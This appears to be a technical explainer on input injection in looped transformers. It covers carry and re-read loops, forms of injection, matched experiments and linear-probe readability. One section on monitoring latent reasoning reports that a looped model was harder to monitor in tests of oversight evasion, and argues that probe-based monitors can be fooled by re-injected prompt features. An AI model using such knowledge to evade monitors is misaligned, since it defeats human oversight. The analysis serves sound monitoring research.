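# Input injection in looped transformers: does the loop re-derive input features or only preserve them?

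## Looped transformers and the question of what the loop does with its input

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, is a neural network that applies one block of layers several times, with the same weights each time, before it produces an output. Ordinary transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, send their data once through a stack of distinct layers. A looped transformer gets its depth from repetition, so a model with few parameters can carry out a long computation. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, and research groups have since released looped language models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters.

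Many looped transformers feed an encoding of the prompt back into the block at every repetition, a practice called input injection. This makes the model's internal state harder to interpret. If a property of the prompt is detectable in that state after the first, fifth and thirtieth repetitions, the block may be computing the property each time, or the property may be detectable only because the encoding is fed in again.

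### From tokens to a loop

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. From then on every token position has a vector of its own, and each layer works by adding something to these vectors. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. A layer has two parts. Attention lets a position take in information from other positions, in a language model only from earlier ones and itself, by adding a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. The feed-forward part, a small network also called an MLP, then processes each position separately. Apart from normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors, a layer has the form that Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues give in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026):

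X̂ = X + Attn(X),  X′ = X̂ + MLP(X̂)

Here X holds the vectors of all positions. Because both steps are additions, whatever a layer does not cancel passes through it.

A looped transformer puts some of its layers into a cycle. In the most common design the whole model comes to three lines:

e = P(x)

h_(t+1) = f(h_t, e), for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

p = C(h_T)

The prelude P, a few layers that run once, turns the tokens x into the encoded input e. The core f is the looped block. Each application of the core, called an iteration, takes e and the loop state h_t, which has one vector per token position, and returns the next loop state. After T iterations the coda C, also a few layers that run once, turns the last loop state into probabilities for the next token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, who built the looped language model Huginn, named these three parts in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with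 Latent Reasoning*. Some designs add h_t and e, while others join them end to end and project the result back to the original width.

### Carry loops and re-read loops

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, classify looped models by whether the loop receives e at every iteration. In a carry loop, the prompt enters once, as the starting state h_0, and the update is h_(t+1) = f(h_t). Later iterations can use only the information about the prompt that the loop state has kept. A re-read loop receives e at every iteration, and in the models they studied its state starts from random noise.

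Ouro is the standard example of a carry loop. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained it in two sizes by running the entire layer stack four times, with no prelude or coda. They also applied the output head, which predicts the next token, after every iteration and trained all four predictions, so each loop state has to be usable as an answer. Huginn is a re-read loop with a core of only four layers. Its developers drew the number of iterations at random during training. They chose injection and a random starting state because earlier work had found that together these help the state settle to the same place wherever it began. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the same name, designed to make such training more stable. The model also injects its input at every iteration, and it loops the middle third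 of its layers.

| Model | Parameters | Layers before, in and after the loop | Iterations in training | Layer runs in one pass | Starting state | Input injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | 96 | token embeddings | none |
| Ouro-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 0, 48, 0 | 4 | 192 | token embeddings | none |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 2, 4, 2 | random, mean 32 | 132 (at 32 iterations) | random noise | every iteration |
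| Parcae-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 8, 8, 8 | random, mean 8 | 80 (at 8 iterations) | random noise | every iteration |

The difference showed when Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the state where each loop begins. Noise four times as large as the entry state made every carry model produce broken or unrelated text, while noise fifty times as large left the re-read models mostly unaffected. The comparison is uneven because the noise damages a carry model's only copy of the encoded prompt, whereas a re-read model's starting state was random anyway. The result therefore mainly confirms where each kind of model keeps its prompt, and shouldn't be taken as a general measure of robustness.

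*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi et al., 2026) sorts most looped language models into two lineages, one following Ouro and the other Huginn, and treats both as special cases of one general scheme. The scheme reduces to an Ouro-style model when the prelude, injection and coda all do nothing. Huang, Shi and colleagues say that injection gives every iteration a direct path back to the input, so the loop state no longer has to carry everything in the prompt that later iterations might need.

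Comparing Huginn directly with Ouro cannot isolate the effect of that path, though. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) examines both models and notes that they differ in injection, supervision and training recipe. Ouro was also trained on far more text, 7.7 trillion tokens compared with 800 billion for Huginn.

### Linear probes

To find out what a loop state contains, researchers often train a linear probe on it. A linear probe is a classifier that computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the entries of an internal vector h plus a constant, and predicts that a property is present if the result is positive. Researchers fit w and b on vectors from some prompts and test them on vectors from others. If the probe succeeds on these held-out prompts, the property is linearly readable. Blayney and colleagues, for instance, trained probes on the vectors after every run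 of a layer to predict the answers to multiple-choice questions.

Suppose a loop state had only two numbers. Prompts for a German reply give the points (2, 1), (3, −1) and (2, 0), and prompts for a Spanish reply give (−2, 1), (−1, −1) and (−3, 0). The vertical line through zero has all the German points on its right and the Spanish points on its left. Two groups that a straight line can divide like this are linearly separable, and a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 classifies all six points correctly. The same principle applies in a real model, where the vectors have thousands of entries and the line becomes a flat surface of many dimensions.

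Now suppose the two numbers encode two separate yes-or-no facts about the prompt, +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the probe tests whether the facts agree. They agree at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and disagree at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No line can separate the first pair of points from the second. A successful probe would need w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b to be positive, and adding them gives 2b > 0. It would also need to be negative at both disagreeing points, which gives 2b < 0 in the same way. So no linear probe can extract whether the facts agree, even though the two numbers determine it. If some layer multiplies the two numbers and writes the product into a third entry, a linear probe can read the answer from that entry, which is 1 when the facts agree and −1 when they do not.

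A probe's result depends on how a vector encodes information, so a layer's computation can make an unreadable property readable. A property can also be readable without any computation by the core.

### Stored, re-supplied or re-derived

If the prompt is "Reply in German: what is the capital of France?", a probe at the last token position might detect the requested language after every iteration. At least three different processes would produce this result.

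The feature may be stored, meaning it entered the loop state once and later iterations added other material to the residual stream without disturbing it. It may be re-supplied, meaning the core's updates erase it in each iteration and injection restores it from e before the core runs again. Or it may be re-derived, meaning the core's attention and feed-forward layers compute it again in every iteration, for example by attending from the last position to the word "German" and converting the information there into a marker for the language of the reply. Storage and re-supply both count as preservation because the core doesn't compute the feature in either case.

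Prairie and colleagues write the loop update in a form that makes the distinction easier to see:

h_(t+1) = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)

The matrix A determines how much of the old state survives, B determines how the input enters, and R is the contribution of the attention and feed-forward layers. In a one-dimensional version, the state is a single number whose correct value, s, is +1 for German and −1 for Spanish, and the update is h_(t+1) = a·h_t + b·s + r. If a = 1, b = 0, r = 0 and the state starts at s, the loop preserves it. If a = 0, b = 1 and r = 0, injection writes s into the state at every iteration. If a = b = 0, the state still equals s after every iteration as long as the layers compute r = s afresh each time. A probe would be right every time in all three cases, so its accuracy can't distinguish between them.

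Mixtures are also possible, and are probably common in trained networks. If a = b = 0.5, r = 0 and the number starts at zero, it goes to 0.5s, 0.75s and 0.875s, approaching s. Its sign is correct from the first iteration. Once it has settled, half of its value comes from the latest injection and half from earlier ones.

The three terms match the three explanations only roughly, because the layers inside R can learn to copy a feature as well as compute one. Copying something already in the loop state is storage, even though R produces the copy. Blayney and colleagues also note that this form does not hold for Ouro or Huginn, which both normalise the residual stream inside the loop. For those two models, the form is only an aid to thinking.

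The architecture settles some cases in advance. A carry loop such as Ouro cannot re-supply a prompt feature, because nothing enters after the start, so a feature that is readable in its fourth iteration has either stayed in the state or been recomputed from it. Huginn and Parcae start from noise, so everything the first iteration contains about the prompt came from e. From the second iteration on, all three explanations are possible. Re-derivation can use either the newly injected e or the traces that earlier iterations left behind, and a core that recomputes a feature from e every time does not need to keep it in the state.

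### Features that the input does not contain

The requested language is an easy feature because the prompt names it. Other features exist only if the model computes them. Wang and Reid used the riddle "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which takes two steps, from the boot to Italy and from Italy to its currency. The prompt doesn't contain the word "Italy", so if it becomes detectable inside the model, some layer has computed it.

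*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) applies the same idea under tighter control, using small looped transformers with a four-layer core and a vocabulary of 217 tokens. A query names a starting entity and a chain of relations, much like asking for the employer of Anna's mother. Training rewards only the last entity in the chain. The intermediate entities, such as Anna's mother, appear in neither the query nor the target answer. The study fits a separate linear classifier for every iteration, layer and step of the chain to find where each intermediate entity becomes readable.

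Such features help because injection cannot re-supply what e does not contain. But what e contains is an empirical question. The prelude consists of full transformer layers, eight of them in Parcae-1.3B, and it may solve part of a problem before the loop begins. A feature absent from the words of the prompt would then be present in e, and every iteration would receive it already computed. The relevant comparison is therefore with e, or with the token embeddings for Ouro, which has no prelude.

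Knowing that the core computed a feature does not establish how often it did so. If "Italy" becomes readable in the second iteration and remains so until the last, the core may have computed it once and stored it, or it may be solving the riddle again in every iteration.

### Monitoring reasoning that nobody writes down

Much of the interest in this question comes from AI safety. Many current language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers inspect that text for signs of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal of its research program. Computation inside a loop produces no such text. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, so part of its reasoning is not in natural language. OpenAI researchers objected that the coverage had caused undue alarm and said the company had limited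 its use of the looped architecture. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI conceded that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and named activation monitoring (watching a model's internal vectors) as one possible addition to its methods.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) lists linear probes among the methods that remain when a model's reasoning steps never become text, but adds that it is unclear whether they recover what a written chain of thought would have shown. In a loop with input injection, a probe that finds a suspicious feature at every depth may be detecting a property of the prompt that is injected again each time, rather than the model's reasoning. This was the case in the small model that Fatima examined in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, where probes on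 the input embedding alone scored perfectly, as did probes inside the loop. A monitor built on such a probe would give its operators only information they could have learned from the prompt.

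## Ways of feeding the input back into the loop, and what they change

Designers who inject the input into a loop must choose which encoding of it to use and how to combine that encoding with the loop state. Researchers have tried at least six ways of combining the two, and their results conflict on whether injection improves a model.

### From weight tying to injection

Later accounts differ on whether the Universal Transformer of 2018 already injected its input. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, credit it with one form of injection. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, instead list it among models that apply the block only to its own previous output. They call this form weight tying:

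Y_(t+1) = M(Y_t), with Y_0 = P

P contains the prompt vectors, M is the block, and Y_t is the block's output after t iterations. This is a carry loop because P enters once.

Deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, gave a stronger reason to inject the input. Such a model uses a numerical solver to find a fixed point, a state that another iteration would leave unchanged, rather than running its block a set number of times. In Part II of *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang and colleagues write the condition as z* = F(z*; x), where x is the input, and point out that it involves only the endpoint, not the path to it. If x appeared only in the starting state, the equation would be the same for every prompt, and the prompt could influence the result only by determining which of several fixed points the loop reaches.

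A loop with a single number as its state shows how the input can be lost without injection. The update h_(t+1) = 0.5·h_t shrinks a starting value s to s/32 after five iterations, and the state approaches zero whether s was +1 or −1. If the loop also adds s at every iteration, the state approaches 2s, so the two inputs stay distinct.

Yang and colleagues studied this effect in linear regression. Each prompt contained up to 40 examples (x_i, y_i) of a random linear function of 20 variables, followed by a new x for which the model had to predict y. Their looped model had a single layer and 0.79 million parameters, against 9.48 million for the ordinary 12-layer transformer they compared it with. It injected the prompt by plain addition:

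Y_(t+1) = M(Y_t + P), with Y_0 = 0

Yang and colleagues also trained a weight-tied version without injection. Its test error rose quickly once the loop ran for more iterations than it had in training. With injection, a model trained for 30 iterations settled on a solution that stayed stable when the loop continued. Models trained with too few iterations could still diverge later, even with injection.

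Regression suits input injection unusually well. Gradient descent can solve it by repeatedly improving an estimate w using Xᵀ(Xw − y), where X and y contain the examples. Each step uses all the examples, so a loop that worked this way would have to keep them in its state or receive them at each iteration. Predicting ordinary text may not require the whole input at every step.

### Combining the loop state with the input

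The main forms of injection differ in what enters the first layer of the core. Let u_t be the vector that enters this layer at one token position, and F be the core's layers, so that h_(t+1) = F(u_t).

**Addition** is the simplest:

u_t = h_t + e

Adding the input to the state on each loop needs no new parameters. But because layers add to the residual stream rather than replacing it, copies of the input can accumulate. If the state started at zero and the core contributed nothing, the core's input u_t would be e, then 2e, then 3e, where e is the embedded input. Normalisation or the layers themselves have to keep the sum from growing too large.

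**Concatenation**, the method in Huginn, joins the two vectors and projects the result back with a learned matrix W:

u_t = W[h_t; e] = W_h h_t + W_e e

The right-hand side splits W into W_h, which acts on the state, and a second half, which acts on the input. Concatenation is therefore addition with a learned matrix in front of each term, and plain addition is the special case in which both matrices are the identity. (A learned constant may also be added.) Since W_h can be any matrix, the model can learn to mix, rotate or erase parts of the old state before the core runs.

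**A diagonal carry**, the method in Parcae, gives the model less freedom. Each entry of the state has its own retention factor, and entries do not mix on the way into the next iteration:

u_t = λ ⊙ h_t + q, with q = δ ⊙ (W e) and λ = exp(−δ ⊙ α)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Parcae also normalises e before this step. The vectors δ and α are learned and positive, so every entry of λ lies between 0 and 1, which helps keep the loop stable. Because δ appears in both terms, an entry that takes in more of the input also keeps less of its old value, for a given α. In the version that Huang and colleagues trained, each entry initially kept about 45 percent of its old value and took in about 80 percent of the normalised input.

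**Injection into queries, keys and values** comes from the deep equilibrium models and bypasses the entrance to the core. An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key sets how much attention the first pays to the second, and the values are what attention then mixes together. With this form of injection, layer j computes all three from the sum

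W_j h + V_j e

where V_j is a further set of learned matrices. The input can therefore change both where attention looks and what it brings back. It never enters the residual stream directly, only as part of attention's output. This blurs the distinction between re-supply and re-derivation, because even a plain copy of an input feature has to pass through the core's attention.

**Orthogonal injection** is the proposal that Huang and colleagues make in Part II. It starts from the diagonal carry but removes whatever part of the carried state points along the injected vector q. With c_t = λ ⊙ h_t, the core receives

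u_t = c_t − ((c_t · q) / (q · q)) q + q

Suppose the injected vector is q = (2, 0). The diagonal carry turns a carried state of (1, 3) into (3, 3) and a carried state of (−1, 3) into (1, 3), so the old state strengthens the input in the first case and weakens it in the second. Orthogonal injection gives (2, 3) in both cases. Its result always has a component along q equal to q itself, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the rest of the state can still change.

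This property helps distinguish storage from re-supply. An orthogonal model has nothing stored along q at the entrance to the core, so anything a probe reads along q at that point must come from the latest injection. Information about the prompt can still survive in other directions, and the core can write along q again before the iteration ends.

### Comparing the forms

Huang and colleagues trained models with each of the four more elaborate forms, using their own implementations of the three older ones. Each model had one prelude layer, two core layers and one coda layer. The number of iterations varied randomly during training, averaging five, and the loop started from noise. They measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) on held-out text at five iterations.

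| Parameters, without embeddings | Queries, keys and values | Concatenation | Diagonal carry | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 7.13 | 6.89 | 6.71 | 6.60 |
| 400 million | not trained | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.58 |
| 1.6 billion | not trained | not trained | 3.58 | 3.57 |

Orthogonal injection ranked first at each size, but its lead over the diagonal carry fell from 1.6 percent to 0.3 percent as the models grew. At 1.6 billion parameters, orthogonal injection averaged 58.77 percent accuracy over seven downstream tasks, and the diagonal carry averaged 58.75 percent. The diagonal carry did better on all three tests that required a written-out answer, leading by four points on the programming test MBPP+. Each configuration was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

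At the smallest size, most of the gain from orthogonal injection comes from dropping the normalisation that Parcae applies to e, not from orthogonality. Huang and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Dropping the normalisation lowered perplexity from 6.71 to 6.63, removing the overlap with q lowered it to 6.67, and doing both lowered it to 6.60.

In the same experiments, Huang and colleagues also compared the carried state with the injected vector at about 131,000 token positions after 32 iterations, by which point the state had settled. In the models with a diagonal carry, the two pointed in much the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.81 in the smallest model and 0.91 in the largest. On average, the carried state contributed 1.19 times as much along q as the injection in the smallest model and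 2.43 times as much in the largest. The old state therefore supplied between 54 and 71 percent of the input signal along q, and the latest injection supplied the rest.

Some of this build-up would happen even if the core did nothing. With a retention factor λ, repeated injection alone settles at q/(1 − λ). That is about 1.8 times q at the retention these models started with, while the smallest model reached 2.2 times q. Training may have raised the retention, or the core's layers may be writing along q, and the measurement doesn't distinguish between the two. It does show that a model can receive its input at every iteration and still carry a copy of it in the state that is larger than a single injection.

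All four forms inject the input, so this comparison ranks ways of injecting it but doesn't test whether a model needs injection at all.

### Raw embeddings or prelude output

Looped models also differ in the source of the injected vector e. Huginn and Parcae inject the output of the prelude. A model that loops its entire layer stack has no prelude, so it can only inject the token embeddings.

A token's embedding depends only on that token, whereas the prelude's output can also contain information from earlier tokens. In "Reply in German: what is the capital of France?", the final question mark has the same embedding as any other question mark, so injecting it at that position cannot restore the requested language. The core would have to store the language or re-derive it. The prelude's attention layers may already have moved the language to the question mark, in which case injecting the prelude's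 output supplies it there again at every iteration.

A feature that stays readable at the last position is therefore stronger evidence of storage or re-derivation when the loop injects raw embeddings than when it injects prelude output. Accuracy comparisons have not isolated the effect of where the injected input comes from. The largest set of matched experiments, in Part I of *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, changes both this source and the part of the network that loops at the same time.

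### Matched models with and without injection

For Part I, Huang and colleagues trained two pairs of models from scratch. Each model had 28 distinct layers and 730 million parameters, applied 112 layers per forward pass, and was trained on 336 billion tokens. In the first pair, a 12-layer core ran eight times between an eight-layer prelude and an eight-layer coda. In the second pair, all 28 layers ran four times, as in Ouro. One model in each pair had no input injection, and the other had injection with a diagonal carry like Parcae's. The injected input was the prelude output in the first pair and the token embeddings in the second.

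The table gives each model's score without injection, in percent, and the change in points when Huang and colleagues added it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Middle loop, without | Change | Full stack, without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH-CoT | varied reasoning, with worked examples in the prompt | 48.3 | +6.6 | 45.8 | +1.8 |
| DROP | questions about a passage in the prompt | 39.0 | +1.4 | 36.4 | +0.9 |
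| HumanEval+ | writing code to a specification | 28.7 | +5.5 | 29.9 | +2.4 |
| MBPP+ | writing code to a specification | 43.1 | +4.2 | 41.0 | +4.5 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 47.3 | +2.5 | 46.3 | +1.8 |
| TriviaQA | recall of facts | 28.6 | +0.8 | 28.5 | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag | choosing a plausible continuation | 45.0 | +0.4 | 44.7 | +0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | science questions | 38.5 | −0.9 | 39.4 | −0.3 |
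| GSM8K | mathematical word problems | 62.0 | −2.5 | 55.0 | +0.5 |
| MATH500 | harder mathematics | 32.8 | −3.6 | 20.8 | −1.6 |

Injection raised the average score across the ten benchmarks by 1.4 points for the middle loop and 1.1 for the full-stack loop. Huang and colleagues conclude that it mainly helps on tasks that depend on material in the prompt, such as worked examples, a passage or a specification for code. The two programming tests and BBH-CoT fit this well, since they improved in both pairs. DROP fits less well, since it gained little even though it depends on its prompt more directly than any of the other tests do. The largest gain outside the context-heavy tasks was on MMLU, which Huang and colleagues describe as a test of knowledge.

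Huang and colleagues suggest that the losses in mathematics occur because a long calculation requires the state to move away from the input as intermediate results accumulate, and repeated injection pulls it back. They acknowledge that their experiments do not test this. The losses may also be partly noise. The drop on MATH500 is 18 problems out of 500, and each score has a sampling error of about two points. The researchers also leave repeated training runs with different random seeds to future work, so nobody yet knows how much these scores vary between runs.

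### A case where injection raised the loss

Marchenko and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a model from scratch with the architecture of Ouro-1.4B. They injected the token embeddings by concatenation, using either one projection matrix for all iterations or a separate matrix for each, and started the loop from either a random draw or a learned vector. After 40,000 training steps, about 84 billion tokens, all four combinations had a training loss of 1.90 or 1.91, compared with 1.78 for the same model without injection. Injection raised perplexity by about 13 percent, a far wider gap than any between concatenation and the other forms in the previous comparison. They dropped injection from their main model without testing the variants on benchmarks.

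The same researchers needed injection when they turned an existing model into a looped one. They took Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an ordinary pretrained language model with 28 layers, and trained it further while running the whole stack three times. When each iteration received only the previous output, the second and third iterations predicted text slightly worse than the first, with losses about 0.01 and 0.02 higher. Marchenko and colleagues then mixed the token embeddings back in with a single learned number w:

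u_t = w·e + (1 − w)·h_t

With the same data and random seed, the later iterations now finished about 0.02 below the first. A more flexible alternative, which learned a separate projection of the embedding and the state for each iteration, did not produce this improvement.

The weight w started at 0.97 in that run and at 0.99 in the final recipe, and it changed slowly during training. Each iteration after the first therefore starts from a mixture that is almost all embedding by weight, although the state may contribute more than its 1 to 3 percent weight suggests if its entries are much larger. When the embedding dominates, the block gets nearly the same input each time and has to recompute most context-dependent features. A design like this pushes the model towards re-deriving features, even though it injects the input at every iteration.

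Further iterations helped modestly. In the version trained on instruction data, the third iteration lowered the loss by less than 0.001 compared with the second. With two iterations, the converted model scored 4.3 points higher on GSM8K than the original model given the same additional training. The original model had neither looping nor injection, so this comparison measures their combined effect.

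### Why the results conflict

Different test conditions explain some of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues found that omitting injection hurt performance when they ran the loop for more iterations than in training. Huang and colleagues compared their pairs at the number of iterations used in training, eight or four. A short loop of fixed length can learn to keep what it needs in the residual stream for that long, so a large effect in the regression experiment is compatible with a small one in Part I. Random iteration counts, as in Huginn, should make injection more valuable, because the model has to give good answers after both short and long runs. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments uses random iteration counts with a model that lacks injection.

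Looping a pretrained model also creates a mismatch between the last layer's output and the input the first layer was trained on. During pretraining, Qwen3's first layer received only token embeddings, but the loop feeds it the last layer's output, which was shaped for predicting the next token. Mixing the embeddings back in makes each iteration's input closer to what the first layer received in pretraining. A model trained as a loop from the beginning needs this less because its first and last layers can adapt to each other. In a middle loop, the prelude converts embeddings into the core's format and the coda converts the core's output for prediction, so the core can use one format throughout.

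Neither explanation covers the clash between Part I and the from-scratch experiment in *Closing the Loop*. Both used full-stack loops with four iterations, both injected raw embeddings and both trained from scratch. Yet injection improved eight of ten benchmarks for Huang and colleagues and raised the training loss for Marchenko and colleagues. The remaining differences include:

- **The form of injection.** A diagonal carry passes each entry of the state on separately, while concatenation sends the entire state through a learned matrix at every iteration. Concatenation also did worse than the diagonal carry in the comparison of forms, though by much less than 13 percent.
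- **The starting state.** The injected models in *Closing the Loop* began from a separate vector, whereas the model without injection began from the token embeddings. The comparison therefore changed two things at once.
- **Training and measurement.** Huang and colleagues tried several learning rates, trained on four times as many tokens and reported benchmark scores. Marchenko and colleagues used one constant learning rate with no warm-up in this experiment and reported only training loss.

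The form of injection seems the most likely cause, partly because learned projections also failed in the Qwen3 conversion where a single mixing number worked. Training one full-stack model with each form, using the same schedule and starting state, would show whether the form is the cause.

### Does injection free the loop state?

The usual explanation for the gains is that, with injection, the loop state doesn't have to carry the whole prompt. This would leave more of its limited capacity for the results of the computation.

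A result from Part I is consistent with this: when Huang and colleagues trained the injected middle loop to start from noise instead of from e, so that injection was its only source of information about the prompt, its average over the ten benchmarks was 0.3 points lower than when it started from e. Injection alone can evidently supply the information the loop needs. But the core could still copy the prompt from e into the state in the first iteration and keep it there, so the result does not show that the state stopped carrying the prompt.

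In the Part II measurements of models with a diagonal carry, the settled state contained more of the injected vector q than each injection supplied, and the proportion increased with model size. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, that injection frees the state from storing the input, because the state should then have contained little of q. A weaker version could still be true, since q is only one of the thousands of directions available at each token position. The state could hold a strong copy of q using little of its capacity and still have dropped other details of the prompt, especially those from earlier positions.

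Benchmark scores cannot settle the question, because injection changes several things at once. It gives the training signal a direct route to the prelude at every iteration, which may make the prelude learn better. In the matched pairs of Part I, it also added a decay factor on the old state and a new matrix with about 2.4 million weights. Any of these changes could raise accuracy without changing how much of the prompt the state holds. Conversely, the state could lose most of its information about the prompt without affecting accuracy, if the model had spare capacity. Testing the hypothesis requires measuring what the states of matched models contain, or removing the injected input partway through the loop and checking whether the model can continue without it.

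## Why a re-injected input stays linearly readable at every depth

Input injection can keep a feature readable in the loop state even when the core computes nothing. A loop simple enough to solve by hand shows why, and when the feature gets lost. Real cores are nonlinear, and the clearest mathematical results for them are about loops without injection.

### A loop with its layers removed

To study why looped models become unstable in training, Prairie and colleagues dropped R, the contribution of the attention and feed-forward layers, from the loop update. This leaves a linear loop:

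h_(t+1) = A h_t + B e

They used it to predict when the state grows without limit. It also makes it possible to work out what a linear probe can read, because every state is now a sum of known terms:

h_1 = A h_0 + B e

h_2 = A² h_0 + (I + A) B e

h_3 = A³ h_0 + (I + A + A²) B e

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The pattern continues, so after t iterations

h_t = A^t h_0 + G_t e, with G_t = (I + A + … + A^(t−1)) B

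A^t h_0 is what remains of the starting state, and G_t e is the sum of all the injections so far. The latest injection contributes B e, the one before it A B e, and so on back to the first.

Suppose a linear probe on e reads a feature by computing w·e plus a constant. A probe on the loop state with weights v computes

v·h_t = v·A^t h_0 + (G_tᵀ v)·e

The probe v on the state classifies every prompt just as the probe w on e does if G_tᵀ v = w. Such a v exists exactly when w lies in the row space of G_t, meaning that w is a weighted sum of the rows of G_t. If the loop always starts from the same state, A^t h_0 only adds a constant, which the probe can subtract.

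When G_t is invertible, its row space contains every w, so any feature that a linear probe can find in e is also linearly readable after t iterations, even though this loop has no layers to compute anything. If a probe succeeds at every depth of a trained re-read model, injection alone could therefore explain the result.

### When injection loses a feature

G_t is the product of the sum I + A + … + A^(t−1) and the injection matrix B, so it is invertible only if both factors are. The sum is invertible if every eigenvalue of A has an absolute value below 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. Each eigenvalue λ of A gives the sum an eigenvalue of (1 − λ^t)/(1 − λ), which is never zero when |λ| < 1. Parcae meets this condition because it keeps every entry of its diagonal A between 0 and 1. With plain addition, A and B are both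 the identity and G_t is t times the identity, so the features stay readable while the state keeps growing.

Concatenation allows any A, including some that don't keep the input readable at every depth. If one entry of the state has a carry of −1, repeatedly injecting s gives s, 0, s, 0 and so on, so the feature is unreadable after every even number of iterations.

As long as the sum is invertible, G_t has the same row space as B at every depth, so the features readable after each iteration are exactly those that B does not remove.

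B removes features when it is too narrow. Suppose e has two entries. The first is +1 for German and −1 for Spanish, and the second is +1 for formal and −1 for informal. If the state holds only one number and B adds the two entries, formal German gives 2 and informal Spanish gives −2, but informal German and formal Spanish both give 0. No probe on the state can tell those two apart. A square B also loses information if it is singular, for example if it multiplies the second entry by zero. The core can't recover the lost information, because with addition, concatenation or a diagonal carry it receives only B e.

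A probe may still score well on a feature that B has removed if that feature correlates with one that remains. If most German prompts in a dataset were formal and most Spanish ones informal, the sum of the two entries would predict the language quite accurately.

Parcae does not constrain B. A square matrix with random entries is almost certainly invertible, but training may shrink some directions until very little of the input gets through them. An exact inverse would then still exist mathematically but be of little practical use, so the size of the signal matters more than whether B is invertible.

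### How depth changes the size of the signal

If the prompt enters a linear loop only once, as the starting state, the state after t iterations is h_t = A^t e. The matrix A^t is invertible whenever A is, so in exact arithmetic a loop without injection also keeps every feature readable. But depth reduces the margin, the gap between the two classes that a probe has to separate.

Without injection, a channel with carry a and input s of +1 or −1 starts at s and holds a^t·s after t iterations. With full-strength injection, it starts at zero and holds s·(1 − a^t)/(1 − a) after t iterations. The table gives both values for s = 1.

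| Iterations | Carry 0.5, no injection | Carry 0.5, injection | Carry 0.9, no injection | Carry 0.9, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 1.88 | 0.66 | 3.44 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 1.99 | 0.43 | 5.70 |
| 32 | 0.0000000002 | 2.00 | 0.034 | 9.66 |

With injection, the value levels off at 2 for a carry of 0.5 and at 10 for a carry of 0.9. A higher carry also helps without injection, but it only delays the loss.

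If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to the probe's reading, a probe on the loop without injection would be right about 52 percent of the time after eight iterations at a carry of 0.5, barely better than guessing. Under the same conditions, a probe on the loop with injection would almost never be wrong. At a carry of 0.9 with the same noise, a probe on the loop without injection would still be nearly perfect after eight iterations, but only about 63 percent accurate after 32.

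Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, points out that LayerNorm, a common type of normalisation, gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30). If the whole state shrank evenly, the next normalisation would undo the shrinkage. In practice, a shrinking feature disappears because the core keeps adding new values of ordinary size to the same state.

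A feature has little time to decay over Ouro's four iterations. Even a carry of 0.9 per iteration would preserve about two thirds of it, which may partly explain why Marchenko and colleagues could successfully train a four-iteration loop without injection.

In Huginn, the influence of old states also fades while that of e stays steady. Wang and Reid measured how strongly, on average, a change at one point in the model affects a later point. The influence of the first prelude layer was between 0.26 and 0.37, and that of the second between 0.54 and 0.77, regardless of how many iterations lay in between. The influence of a state inside the loop fell below 0.06 within four or five iterations. For comparison, a carry of 0.5 falls to 0.06 after four. The measurement covers every route from the prelude to the later state, including routes through the core's layers, so it does not separate re-supply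 from re-derivation.

### What carry and injection cannot compute

Buehlmaier built a small loop that comes close to the linear one. The model has a diagonal carry, and its task is to copy a symbol to a later position in the sequence. Each position can attend only to itself and the position before it, so the symbol has to travel one step per iteration. Buehlmaier then cut the block off from the loop state, so that it received only e:

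h_(t+1) = A h_t + f(e)

The block now produces the same output f(e) at every iteration, and the carry can only add up copies of it. With four filler positions between the symbol and its destination, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 9 percent, close to the 7 percent expected from guessing. The same cut-down model scored 100 percent when attention could reach the whole sequence, so that one step was enough.

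At every iteration of such a loop, a probe can read everything that one pass of the block extracts from the input, but the next iteration can't build on that result.

### Adding the layers back as a disturbance

A real core adds R(h_t, e) at every iteration. Buehlmaier proves that this contribution is bounded if the block normalises the inputs to its attention and feed-forward layers. Those layers then receive vectors of limited size, so the total they add cannot exceed a constant set by the weights, however large the state becomes. We can therefore treat the core as a bounded disturbance and calculate the most it could distort an injected feature.

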